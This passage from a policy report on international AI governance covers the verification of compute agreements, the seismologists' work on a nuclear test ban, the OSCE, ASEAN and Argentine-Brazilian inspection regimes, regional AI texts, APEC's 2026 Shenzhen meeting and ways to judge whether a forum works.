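| New features on chips | Five and a half to eight years (Ansari) | Hard to inspect for hidden functions |

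The shortest estimates may mislead, because a device built in several months may not be good enough to catch a government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until research progresses substantially. The estimate of "a few years" is measured from the start of a serious effort, and it isn't clear that one has begun. The studies are also less independent than they look, since Miles Brundage helped write both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and both MIRI ones.

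Some agreements need none of this technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, and could verify the sharing of AI chips or knowledge of AI risks if they accepted some danger of misuse. They think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious work. Even then, they expect states to be able to verify little about AI-enabled weapons, because weapons move around and their owners want to keep their workings secret.

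### How a training run shrinks out of sight

Suppose governments agree to declare any data centre large enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips, which draw about 41 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. Satellite images would very probably reveal a site of that size.

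Now suppose that better training methods cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third every year.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,700 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

After about 15 months, the site falls below the 10 megawatts needed for reliable satellite detection. By the third year, the run is also below the EU's compute threshold. If on-chip meters took five and a half years to arrive, the run would by then need only about 70 chips. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, but its direction is clear enough. A developer trying to hide could also make the work less conspicuous in other ways, so these figures are, if anything, too favourable to the inspector.

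A rule based on visible size therefore soon stops keeping a particular capability out of reach, though it can show for longer who is building something more powerful than anything that exists. Leading companies have so far used their efficiency gains to pursue bigger ambitions, and their newest data centres are far larger than 41 megawatts. Governments can keep watching those, but they should not assume that a country without a huge data centre lacks last year's AI capabilities.

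Lowering the size limit every year would help only for a while, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and are much more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden computing power would fail before the other parts of an agreement, and they find that the eight detailed proposals they compared cover it less than the monitoring of known sites. Tracking chips from the factory would make more sense, since only the existing stock would then have to be found. That stock is still a problem, because one percent of the 3.4 million chips that Epoch could not clearly place would be enough for the original run.

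### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments have prepared to verify an agreement before negotiating it. From 1976 to 1996, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which included seismologists from rival states, worked out how to monitor a nuclear test ban that their governments had not yet negotiated. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a first-hand account by one of the group's Italian members.

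The problem dated from September 1957, when the United States exploded a small nuclear device under the Nevada desert and no radioactive material escaped. Only seismic waves could reveal such a test from far away, and small earthquakes produce them too. The American Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the explosion only up to 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, citing a recording in Alaska that contained many similar signals from other causes.

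Experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 and considered a British plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. The network would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. Nobody built the network. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides could detect them, but not underground.

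Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva until July 1973. After the last meeting, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a usable system. They wanted a standing group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden put the idea to the Geneva disarmament conference, which created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

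The group had to specify a network of stations, a way to send data between countries, and centres to analyse the data. It adopted its reports by consensus, but the members kept this rule from blocking their work. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), for example, put results from individual countries in appendices that did not need everyone's approval.

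The group's first full report, in March 1978, proposed more than 50 stations that would exchange data over the World Meteorological Organization's weather network. Each station would routinely send a few measurements of every signal and provide the full recording on request. After small data exchanges in 1980 and 1981, the group ran three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
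|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000 | Over 50 | Over 200, including some that detected underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air or radioactive particles | One prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia |

The first trial began at a tense point in the Cold War, with Soviet and American centres receiving the same messages. It showed that the weather network could carry the basic measurements, but also that the stations were badly distributed, because each country had offered the stations it had.

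The second trial, which added full recordings, had more instructive faults. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so they picked up many quarry blasts. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), a fifth of the signal reports arrived late. The four data centres worked on largely the same data, but only about 40% of the events in the final lists were identified by all four. The group had also not yet studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the question governments would care about most.

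By the third trial, the group had moved to a single centre, so it no longer had to reconcile four different answers. It decided on the trial in 1993, shortly before the treaty negotiations opened in January 1994. *Norway's NDC* (1996) describes one of the trial's aims as giving the negotiators relevant technical information in time. The negotiators could therefore discuss a network that was already running. The group held its last meeting in August 1996, a month before the General Assembly adopted the treaty. North and Stead record that the treaty organisation's own centre in Vienna took over the work on 20 February 2000.

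The group had long mandates and was largely free to organise itself, and scientific institutions in many countries contributed people and equipment. The scientists could practise every day on earthquakes, so no government had to explode a bomb or admit to anything. Ordinary training runs could serve the same purpose for AI, since checking whether a device correctly describes a harmless run is a useful first test.

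AI is harder to verify than nuclear testing in two ways. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates, while most computation can be studied only from inside the data centre. The computing power needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, whereas a bomb of a given size shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1976. An AI group would need to run its first large trial sooner than the seismologists, who waited eight years.

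### Work that needs no agreement

A forum should probably first set up a technical group of engineers appointed by governments. The group should have a mandate of several years and a separate chair, so that an argument over chips or tariffs doesn't stop its work. It should report what each verification method can detect and how often it fails, and leave governments to decide how much certainty they need. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each tool of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with what AI would need. A new group could use such a list as its first agenda.

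Some discussion of verification has already started. Robert Trager of Oxford University, a lead author of the Oxford report, led a series of sessions on it at a UN technology summit in 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists proposals from these sessions, such as registries of AI systems and compulsory fact sheets about models. United Nations University describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that counts checks on computing power among the most promising verification methods. These discussions are open, with no trials and no fixed membership, much like the seismologists' meetings before 1976.

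Exchanging test methods is a natural next step, because each side can explain how it tests without handing over a model. Experts have done this unofficially even for military systems. In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, American, Indian, European and Chinese participants finished a joint paper on testing weapons that use AI (CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024)). Governments should keep some test questions secret, since a developer that knows them all can train a model to pass. They can still share the scoring rules, the number of attempts and how they check a tester's work.

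The group would learn more from a trial inspection than from another paper. In 2009, Britain and Norway practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear power so that no real secrets were at risk. For AI, a company in a neutral country could train a harmless model on a few hundred chips and declare all but one of its computing jobs. American and Chinese inspectors would then separately try to find the undeclared job. The group should publish failures as well as successes, because a method that misses a hidden job in a friendly exercise would probably miss one in a real inspection.

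Shared research best suits the devices outside the chip. The two sides could design a network tap together, build it in an older factory that both can inspect, and invite outsiders to try to break it. The tap does not need the most advanced chips, so neither side would have to reveal its best manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues also suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from secret military sites, which each can do alone. This costs little if planned before construction, but moving a data centre later would be very expensive.

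### Whether checks or promises should come first

Advocates of putting verification first argue that a promise nobody can check restrains only honest states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme after signing it. Better monitoring can also make an agreement possible where goodwill has failed, if each side would stop only when it could see that the other had stopped. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about technology that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It cites the test ban, among other precedents, to argue that states should develop shared measurements and independent monitoring well before anyone deploys the technology.

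Those who want promises first reply that no government pays for monitoring without a rule to monitor. Engineers also need to know the rule, because a limit on training calls for different equipment from a duty to test before release. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed this order, with states signing it in 1968 and agreeing on the standard terms for inspections only in 1971. Insisting on verification first can also be a polite way to refuse an agreement, since a government that dislikes it can always ask for a lower error rate. The 1958 quarrel over 20 or 100 suspicious events a year shows how easily a technical disagreement can serve a political purpose.

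The seismologists' experience partly supports both sides. Governments paid for monitoring research for 18 years before negotiations began, but the early work was cheap because it used existing stations and borrowed communication lines. The third trial, which ran continuously and used a much larger network, started only after treaty negotiations had begun. So a forum can reasonably ask for money for research and small trials now, but it should not expect governments to put devices in every data centre until they are close to agreeing on a rule. Good monitoring also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will enter into force, since the test ban treaty has an excellent network but still lacks the ratifications it needs.

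Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have published a position on whether a promise or technical work should come first. The closest is Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026. He said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This would be technical work without a prior promise, but exchanging methods would not let either side check the other's models.

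Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the modest results of that month's summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If he is right, an exchange of testing methods is about as much as a forum can get from the two governments for now. Some people outside government want more. The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, asked for tools to pace AI development to be prepared before anyone decides to use them.

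A forum can begin with promises that its members can already check, without settling the whole dispute. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did this by banning only the nuclear tests that both sides could detect. An AI equivalent would be a duty to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, which satellites can largely confirm today. For rules that are harder to verify, such as a limit on training, members could adopt the rule now and have it take effect once the technical group reports that it can detect violations at an agreed rate. They should also set a deadline for that report.

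## What regional forums show

Neighbouring rivals have negotiated over thresholds and inspections since the 1970s, so regional bodies have a much longer record than any AI forum. Three security bodies show how widely the results can differ. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) is an annual meeting of foreign ministers from Asia, the Pacific, North America and Europe. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has detailed rules on military exercises. ABACC, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites.

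| | ARF | OSCE | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 57 | 2 |
| Decision rule | Consensus, no voting | Consensus, with a narrow exception | Both must agree |
| Can a member raise a dispute? | Yes, but nobody has to answer | Yes, and the other state owes a reply within 48 hours | Yes, in a joint commission |
| Thresholds and checks | None | Troop levels, advance notice, inspections | Accounts of all nuclear material, inspections |
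| Under strain | Members settled disputes elsewhere | Russia used the loopholes, then ignored the rules | Inspections continued |

### The ASEAN Regional Forum and its three stages

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) started the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) in 1994. Its participants include the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, both Koreas and the European Union. Before the second meeting, in Brunei in August 1995, ASEAN wrote a concept paper planning the forum's development in three stages. Governments would first build confidence, for example by explaining their defence policies to each other. They would then develop preventive diplomacy, stepping in to keep disputes from turning into conflicts. Finally, they would set up mechanisms for resolving conflicts.

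China and other cautious governments insisted on weakening the third stage, according to *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015), a chapter by Rodolfo Severino, a former ASEAN secretary-general. The ASEAN Regional Forum's 1995 chairman's statement from Brunei calls that stage the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts", which does not commit members to resolving them. The ministers also agreed to move "at a pace comfortable to all participants", which meant the forum could move only as fast as its slowest member.

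Governments could still raise disputes. The Brunei statement expressed concern about overlapping territorial claims and said that "all other ARF member states" called on countries planning nuclear tests to stop. The word "other" let the chairman record a view that China, which was still testing, did not share. China exploded its next device 16 days later. The forum could embarrass a member but had no procedure for further action.

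The ARF has largely remained in the first stage. A paper it adopted in Hanoi, ASEAN Regional Forum (2001), restated the three stages, and a work plan on preventive diplomacy followed in 2011. ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) still allowed preventive diplomacy only by consensus and on invitation. The ARF took one of its few practical steps in 2012, when it sent a small team of experts to observe elections in Timor-Leste.

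Many of the same governments accepted outside help with disputes through other channels. Cossa and Evans (2019), in *The ASEAN Regional Forum at 25*, list a peace agreement in the Indonesian province of Aceh, a maritime boundary between Australia and Timor-Leste, and several cases before international courts. They say none of this happened inside the ARF because several members are rivals, many don't want a large group involved in their disputes, and those who do want help can find more professional mediators and judges. Cossa and Evans belonged to the ARF's own group of experts for many years and had reason to praise it, so their account is fairly convincing.

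The plan was probably also at fault. It gave no date for the second stage and no test of whether the first was complete. The concept paper predicted that governments would refuse "intrusive" mechanisms until they had a high degree of confidence in each other. But rivals may never gain that confidence without some way of checking on each other. The paper put advance notice of major military deployments on a list for later, and the ARF has never introduced such notice.

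Scholars who defend the ARF judge it by a different standard. Amitav Acharya, a political scientist who studies Asian regional bodies, credits ASEAN with adapting the European idea that rivals should seek security with each other rather than against each other. ASEAN left out the binding rules and intrusive methods, which made the idea acceptable to governments that feared interference. Alastair Iain Johnston, who studies Chinese foreign policy, traced how Chinese diplomats joined the ARF suspecting a plot to restrain China and then became more comfortable with the forum. In 1997 China co-chaired a meeting in Beijing on confidence building.

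This is a real achievement, but it has had little visible effect on behaviour. Michael Leifer, a British scholar of the region, argued in 1996 that the ARF depended on a stable balance of power and could not create one. Later disputes in the South China Sea support his view more than Acharya's. Officials could use a similar AI forum to learn who their counterparts are and what worries them, which has some value when the alternative is no contact. But its founders should not expect the talks to lead to checks.

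Cossa and Evans suggest that the ARF could let a strong majority set the pace and require full consensus only on the most sensitive issues. The Brunei statement also allowed work on the second stage to begin alongside the first where their subjects overlapped, but the ARF barely used this rule. An AI forum could apply both ideas by starting a small trial of inspections among willing members in its first year.

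### How Europe agreed on troop numbers

The OSCE's predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, included 35 states from both sides of the Cold War. It also worked by consensus and began with voluntary measures. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, its members agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead. Other governments could not inspect the exercises, but the promise set a specific troop threshold, so they could see when a country had broken it.

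Talks on stricter rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The Soviet Union had long treated inspections on its territory as spying. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of its general staff, came to Stockholm and accepted inspections. The negotiators' mandate ended on 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that day and finished the text about three days later.

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990, and members have revised it several times since, most recently in 2011.

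| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Duty to invite observers | None | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to check declared units |

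(The table leaves out separate limits for landings and parachute drops, and for some other weapons.)

Under the Stockholm rules, a state could not refuse an inspection unless it had already accepted three that year. No country could inspect the same state more than once a year. The state had 24 hours to reply to a request, and a team of up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request. They could stay for 48 hours, but the host could keep them out of sensitive places. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

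The Vienna Document adds visits to check whether a state's forces match its declaration. Each state accepts one visit a year for every 60 units it declares, up to 15 visits, so a state with 600 units accepts 10. The quotas on visits and inspections protect the host from constant intrusion, but an adversary can plan around them, because a state that has already received its three inspections can refuse another that year.

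Both documents are political commitments rather than treaties, so governments could accept them without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. Governments then routinely exchanged data and inspectors for many years. The exact numbers seem to have mattered more than the legal form, so a designer who can't get an AI treaty should still try to get thresholds, deadlines and quotas into a political text.

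Trust between the two sides was low when the Stockholm talks began, weeks after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. This counts against the ARF's assumption that confidence must come before checks. But the breakthrough came only after a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, decided he wanted better relations with the West. Good drafting could not have replaced that decision, although two and a half years of negotiation had produced a detailed, nearly finished text by the time he made it.

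### Zapad 2017 and the decay of the rules

Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad from 14 to 20 September 2017. They declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers from every OSCE country.

Western governments did not believe the figure. Before the exercise, the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, expected more than 100,000 troops to take part. Afterwards, Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe, estimated that more than 40,000 had. The estimates differ partly because Russia held several other drills during the same weeks, and analysts disagreed about which were part of Zapad.

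Under the Vienna Document, the size of a military activity is the number of troops taking part under a single operational command. A state that wants to exercise 40,000 troops can divide them into four exercises of 10,000, each under its own command. It must then notify its neighbours of all four but need not invite them to observe. If it holds five exercises of 8,000 instead, it need not notify them either. Russia said that the other drills were separate, and its neighbours could not prove otherwise without the access they were denied because of the low figure.

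Belarus invited observers from seven countries anyway, but on its own terms. Some neighbours had feared that Russian troops would stay in Belarus, but the troops went home. The lasting harm was that declared numbers no longer reassured anyone.

A more damaging loophole exempts exercises that begin without warning to the troops themselves from the 42-day notice requirement. The exception makes sense because armies need to test whether they can respond to a surprise. In February 2014 Russia ordered about 150,000 troops into such an exercise, partly near Ukraine's border, while it was seizing Crimea. Ukraine invited unarmed inspectors from other OSCE countries, but armed men turned them back at the edge of the peninsula.

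Western governments proposed lower thresholds and tighter rules for these surprise exercises. Russia said it would not discuss new rules while NATO was trying to contain it, and because decisions required consensus, its refusal blocked the proposals. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces gathering near its border. Russia gave no adequate answer and did not attend the meeting Ukraine then requested. It invaded on 24 February and later stopped supplying the yearly data on its forces.

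Members saw the regime's loopholes for years but could not close them because the state that used them had a veto. That is a fairer criticism than the regime's failure to prevent the war, which a rule about notice could not realistically be expected to do. An AI agreement with a threshold for training runs should state from the beginning how to add up related runs, because such a rule would be hard to add after somebody had begun to split them. Runs that use the same data or build on the same earlier model could count as one unless the developer shows that they are separate.

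When a state refuses to answer a question, other states still learn something. When Russia ignored a procedure that other states had respected for decades, its neighbours learned something about its intentions. This warning added little in 2022 because American intelligence had already given a stronger one. The duty to answer within 48 hours might be more useful for AI than it was in Europe, because satellites reveal much less about AI than about military activity.

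### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

During the 1970s, Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule and developing nuclear technology. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Each worked on enriching uranium outside international inspection. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction, and the same equipment can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb.

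The two governments went from rivalry to inspections over about twelve years.

1. In 1979 they settled a dispute with Paraguay over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.
2. Each told the other before announcing a breakthrough. Argentina informed Brazil in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil returned the courtesy in 1987.
3. In 1985 the new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, created a joint working group on nuclear policy. Sarney visited Argentina's secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited a Brazilian one the next year.
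4. In November 1990 their successors agreed on a common system for keeping accounts of nuclear material.
5. In July 1991 a treaty signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, created ABACC to run that system. In December both countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which took effect in 1994.

Each nuclear site records the material it receives, holds and sends away. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors compare the records with what they can weigh and measure, and use seals and cameras between visits. The international agency checks the same sites and draws its own conclusions, which helps convince other countries that the two neighbours aren't covering for each other.

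Brazil tested this arrangement in 2004, when it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The dispute, mainly with the international agency, lasted months. Inspectors could eventually check the pipes, valves and containers around the centrifuges but could not see all of the centrifuges.

This can work because all the uranium that enters a plant either leaves it or stays inside. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and its waste contains 0.3%. The amount of product in kilograms is 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) / (*p* − 0.3), where *p* is the percentage of uranium-235 in the product. The plant would produce about 111 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4%, or less than 5 kilograms of weapons material at 90%. An inspector who weighs the containers and takes samples can tell which one it made without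 seeing how the plant works.

ABACC is now 35 years old and has survived several changes of government in both countries, as well as open hostility between presidents Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Its ability to catch determined cheating is unproven because no such case is known, but it has shown that rivals can inspect each other without giving up every commercial secret.

Conditions were unusually favourable. Neither country had a bomb or a decisive lead, and both new civilian governments wanted control over programmes that their armed forces had run. They also faced pressure from the same outsiders, and a joint inspectorate let them relieve it without immediately joining a treaty they disliked. The United States and China have none of these advantages, though each may fear what the other's systems could do by accident. The early steps are easier to copy. Before agreeing to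 inspections, each government could give the other advance notice of announcements about major AI advances, or invite a senior official to visit a data centre.

### Regional texts on AI

Most regional work on AI so far is advisory. The exceptions are in Europe, where the EU has a law that sets a compute threshold and allows fines on companies, and the Council of Europe has a treaty.

| Text | Date | Governments | Legal force |
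|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Declaration | October 2023 | 20 in Latin America and the Caribbean | None |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics | February 2024 | ASEAN's ten members at the time | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Adopted May 2024 | 46 members; other states can join | Binding on states that ratify it, once it is in force |
| African Union strategy | July 2024 | 55 member states | None |
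| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | 27 member states | Binding law, phased in over several years |
| APEC AI Initiative | November 2025 | 21 economies | None |

ASEAN's guide is mainly for companies and other organisations that develop or use AI. It explains how they can assess risks, decide how much a person should supervise a system, and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. ASEAN added advice on generative AI in 2025. Reuters reported in 2023 that EU officials had urged Southeast Asian governments to follow Europe's stricter approach, but that a draft of the guide was more business-friendly. The guide is voluntary and members can go further, as Vietnam did when it passed its own AI law in December 2025.

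The African Union's strategy concentrates on skills, data, computing power and uses of AI in areas such as farming and health. It recommends that governments write national policies but does not require them to. Africa's experience with a binding text partly explains this caution. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it did not get the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect until 2023. Ministers can endorse a strategy without waiting for ratifications, so they can replace it sooner when it goes out of date.

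Latin American ministers met in Santiago in 2023, with help from UNESCO, and called for AI that respects human rights and suits the region's needs. Meetings in Cartagena and Montevideo produced further declarations in 2024. The Montevideo meeting also adopted a regional work plan, so participants at the next meeting can ask about specific items in it.

None of these three regions is home to a developer of the most advanced AI, so a capability threshold there would bind few domestic companies. The lack of thresholds is therefore a less serious failing than it would be in a group that included the United States or China. Governments in these regions still control who may build a data centre or sell an AI service on their territory. They could use that control together, but the existing texts do little to coordinate it.

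### The Council of Europe's concessions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI. Its 46 members negotiated with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

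The central dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The original aim was to cover them as well as public authorities, but the United States and several other governments wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector. Under the compromise, each party applies the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

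The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes most research and development. Parties must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban, but the text doesn't name any and contains no capability threshold. A conference of the parties will follow up, and each party must report on what it has done, but nobody will inspect models or data centres.

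Supporters of the compromise could reasonably say that a treaty without the country with most of the leading AI companies would achieve little. But the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly wanted companies and public bodies treated alike. The United States signed under President Biden, though signing does not oblige a country to carry out a treaty. Trump's later opposition to international rules makes American ratification very unlikely for now, but the concessions remain in the text for everyone else.

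The negotiators could have kept the stronger rule and let a state opt out with a declaration that expires after, say, five years. The United States could still have signed, and the stronger rule would have applied to other states by default. Weakening the rule for everyone is justified only if the reluctant state is likely to ratify, and a signature in the last months of an administration is poor evidence that it will.

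### APEC in Shenzhen

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) includes both the United States and China. Its members join as economies rather than states, so Taiwan can take part as Chinese Taipei. That matters for AI because a registry that tracked advanced chips from the factory would need Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN. APEC also includes South Korea and Japan, but not the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML.

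APEC's leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at their 2025 meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. The initiative's opening is about innovation, productivity and growth (APEC (2025)). In July 2026 a high-level forum agreed to cooperate on secure development, responsible use, a good environment for innovation, and wide participation in the benefits (APEC (2026)).

China hosted the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Taiwan's delegation, however, said that China had wanted agreement on the final text by that evening but hadn't got it, and that members were still arguing over words such as "AI" and "SI", the American abbreviation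 for superintelligence. The delegation added that the dispute wasn't only between the United States and China, and that APEC often negotiates until the last minute (聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026)).

The leaders adopted a text, which the host called an "Outlook" instead of the usual "Declaration". On AI, they mainly praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", as Cooperativa's *Seguridad energética y cadenas de suministro, claves en la declaración final* (2026) reports. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) is therefore generous in describing the text as a four-year roadmap that includes AI governance. The leaders also adopted a separate statement on using new technologies to create jobs and prosperity.

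The Chinese text reproduced in TMTPost's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) encourages members to deal with the deliberate misuse of AI and other new technologies. The English version of that sentence in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* mentions only "digital and emerging technologies". TASS may have translated the sentence itself. If it quoted the official English, the negotiators seem to have settled at least one dispute over wording by using a different term in each language. Such a mismatch is harmless in a text that imposes no duties, but it would be a serious flaw in one that defined a threshold.

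Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle SI" and would not allow it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

The United States accepts some international commitments on AI. On 15 November, four days before Trump's speech, it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, Asianet Newsable reports. Four of the nine (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) also belong to APEC. Washington seems to object much less to commitments within a group it has chosen, especially when they restrict outsiders' access to technology.

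APEC was unlikely to produce a binding rule in any case, because its cooperation is voluntary. The Outlook describes it as an incubator for ideas. Its leaders can't always agree even on a text, and in 2018 they failed to issue one. APEC can realistically do technical work that some members want and the others don't mind, such as developing common ways to record chip shipments. Vietnam hosts the leaders in 2027, and a pilot by a few willing members would not need Trump to change his mind about regulation.

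### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference is that an inspector can count troops, while a model's score depends on how it is tested. The Zapad dispute suggests that this difference is somewhat less clear-cut, because it was mainly about which troops belonged to the same exercise, which counting could not settle. A compute threshold has a clear unit of measurement, but it raises the same question about which related training runs to count together.

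The Vienna Document is therefore a fairly good template for notices about data centres and large training runs, but a poor one for capability thresholds. Uranium accounting is even less suitable for AI, because it relies on the fact that uranium taken from a plant is missing from that plant. Somebody can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds every declared model where it should be has learned nothing about whether copies exist.

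Regional bodies also benefit from shared borders. Neighbours fear the same war or nuclear accident, and their many other dealings let them reward or punish each other. Argentina and Brazil, for example, created ABACC in the same year that they helped found Mercosur, a common market. The United States and China are an ocean apart, and each can develop AI without the other seeing much of it. A runaway system or a cyberattack could still reach either country within seconds, so they share some of the risks that neighbours face but have few of the habits that neighbours form by dealing with each other.

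The last difference is ownership. Armies belong to governments, and state bodies ran most of the nuclear plants that Argentina and Brazil opened to each other, so a president could order access. Because companies own most of the leading AI models and the data centres that run them, governments would need laws requiring those companies to admit inspectors.

Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, shows that private ownership need not prevent international inspection. Its inspectors have a right of access to privately owned nuclear plants, and the European Commission can penalise the companies directly. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel maker, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside administration for four months over an undeclared shipment of uranium to the United States. But Euratom can do this because its members gave a common authority power over their companies, which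 neither the United States nor China would consider. In a deal between those two, each government would have to grant inspectors access under its own law.

Regional bodies without a leading AI developer among their members can aim for something more modest, such as sharing information about data centres. Southeast Asia hosts a growing number of large ones, many serving American and Chinese customers, and both governments care who uses their chips. ASEAN members could agree to tell each other about every new site above 10 megawatts and to answer another member's questions about a site within a fixed time. They should write the threshold and the deadline into the first agreement, even if compliance is voluntary at first, because the ASEAN Regional Forum is still waiting for its own stronger measures after more than thirty years.

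## Judging whether a forum works

Judging a forum separately on five things it can produce is more useful than counting how many governments came and how many signed, because a forum can do well on one of the five and badly on another. Organisers tend to rely on the counts. By that standard Delhi was the best of the AI summits, although its declaration contained no concrete commitments.

### Five results

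1. Attention. Ministers and journalists take up a subject they had been neglecting. The evidence is press coverage and the rank of the people who came. At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, for example, the Secretary-General warned that this may be "the last generation able to set the terms" for living with machines, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) passed the warning on to its readers.
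2. An agreed text. Governments or companies put their names to the same words. The evidence is the text, the list of endorsers and the reasons that others gave for refusing.
3. Checkable promises. The text names who will do what, and by when, so that an outsider can tell whether it happened. A promise to "continue to work with" somebody doesn't count.
4. Promises kept. The evidence is what exists on the day of the deadline, such as a law, a budget or a published test. Someone other than the party that made the promise should collect it.
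5. Changed behaviour. A party does something that it would not have done without the forum. This is the hardest to show. It takes a record of what the party did before, a comparison with similar parties that promised nothing, or a burst of activity just before a deadline.

A forum can also skip steps and still be useful. Two governments may handle an incident better because their officials know each other from the forum, even if the forum produced no text. Anyone who expects this kind of benefit should say beforehand what would count as evidence, since it is very easy to claim afterwards.

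### How researchers score the G7 and G20

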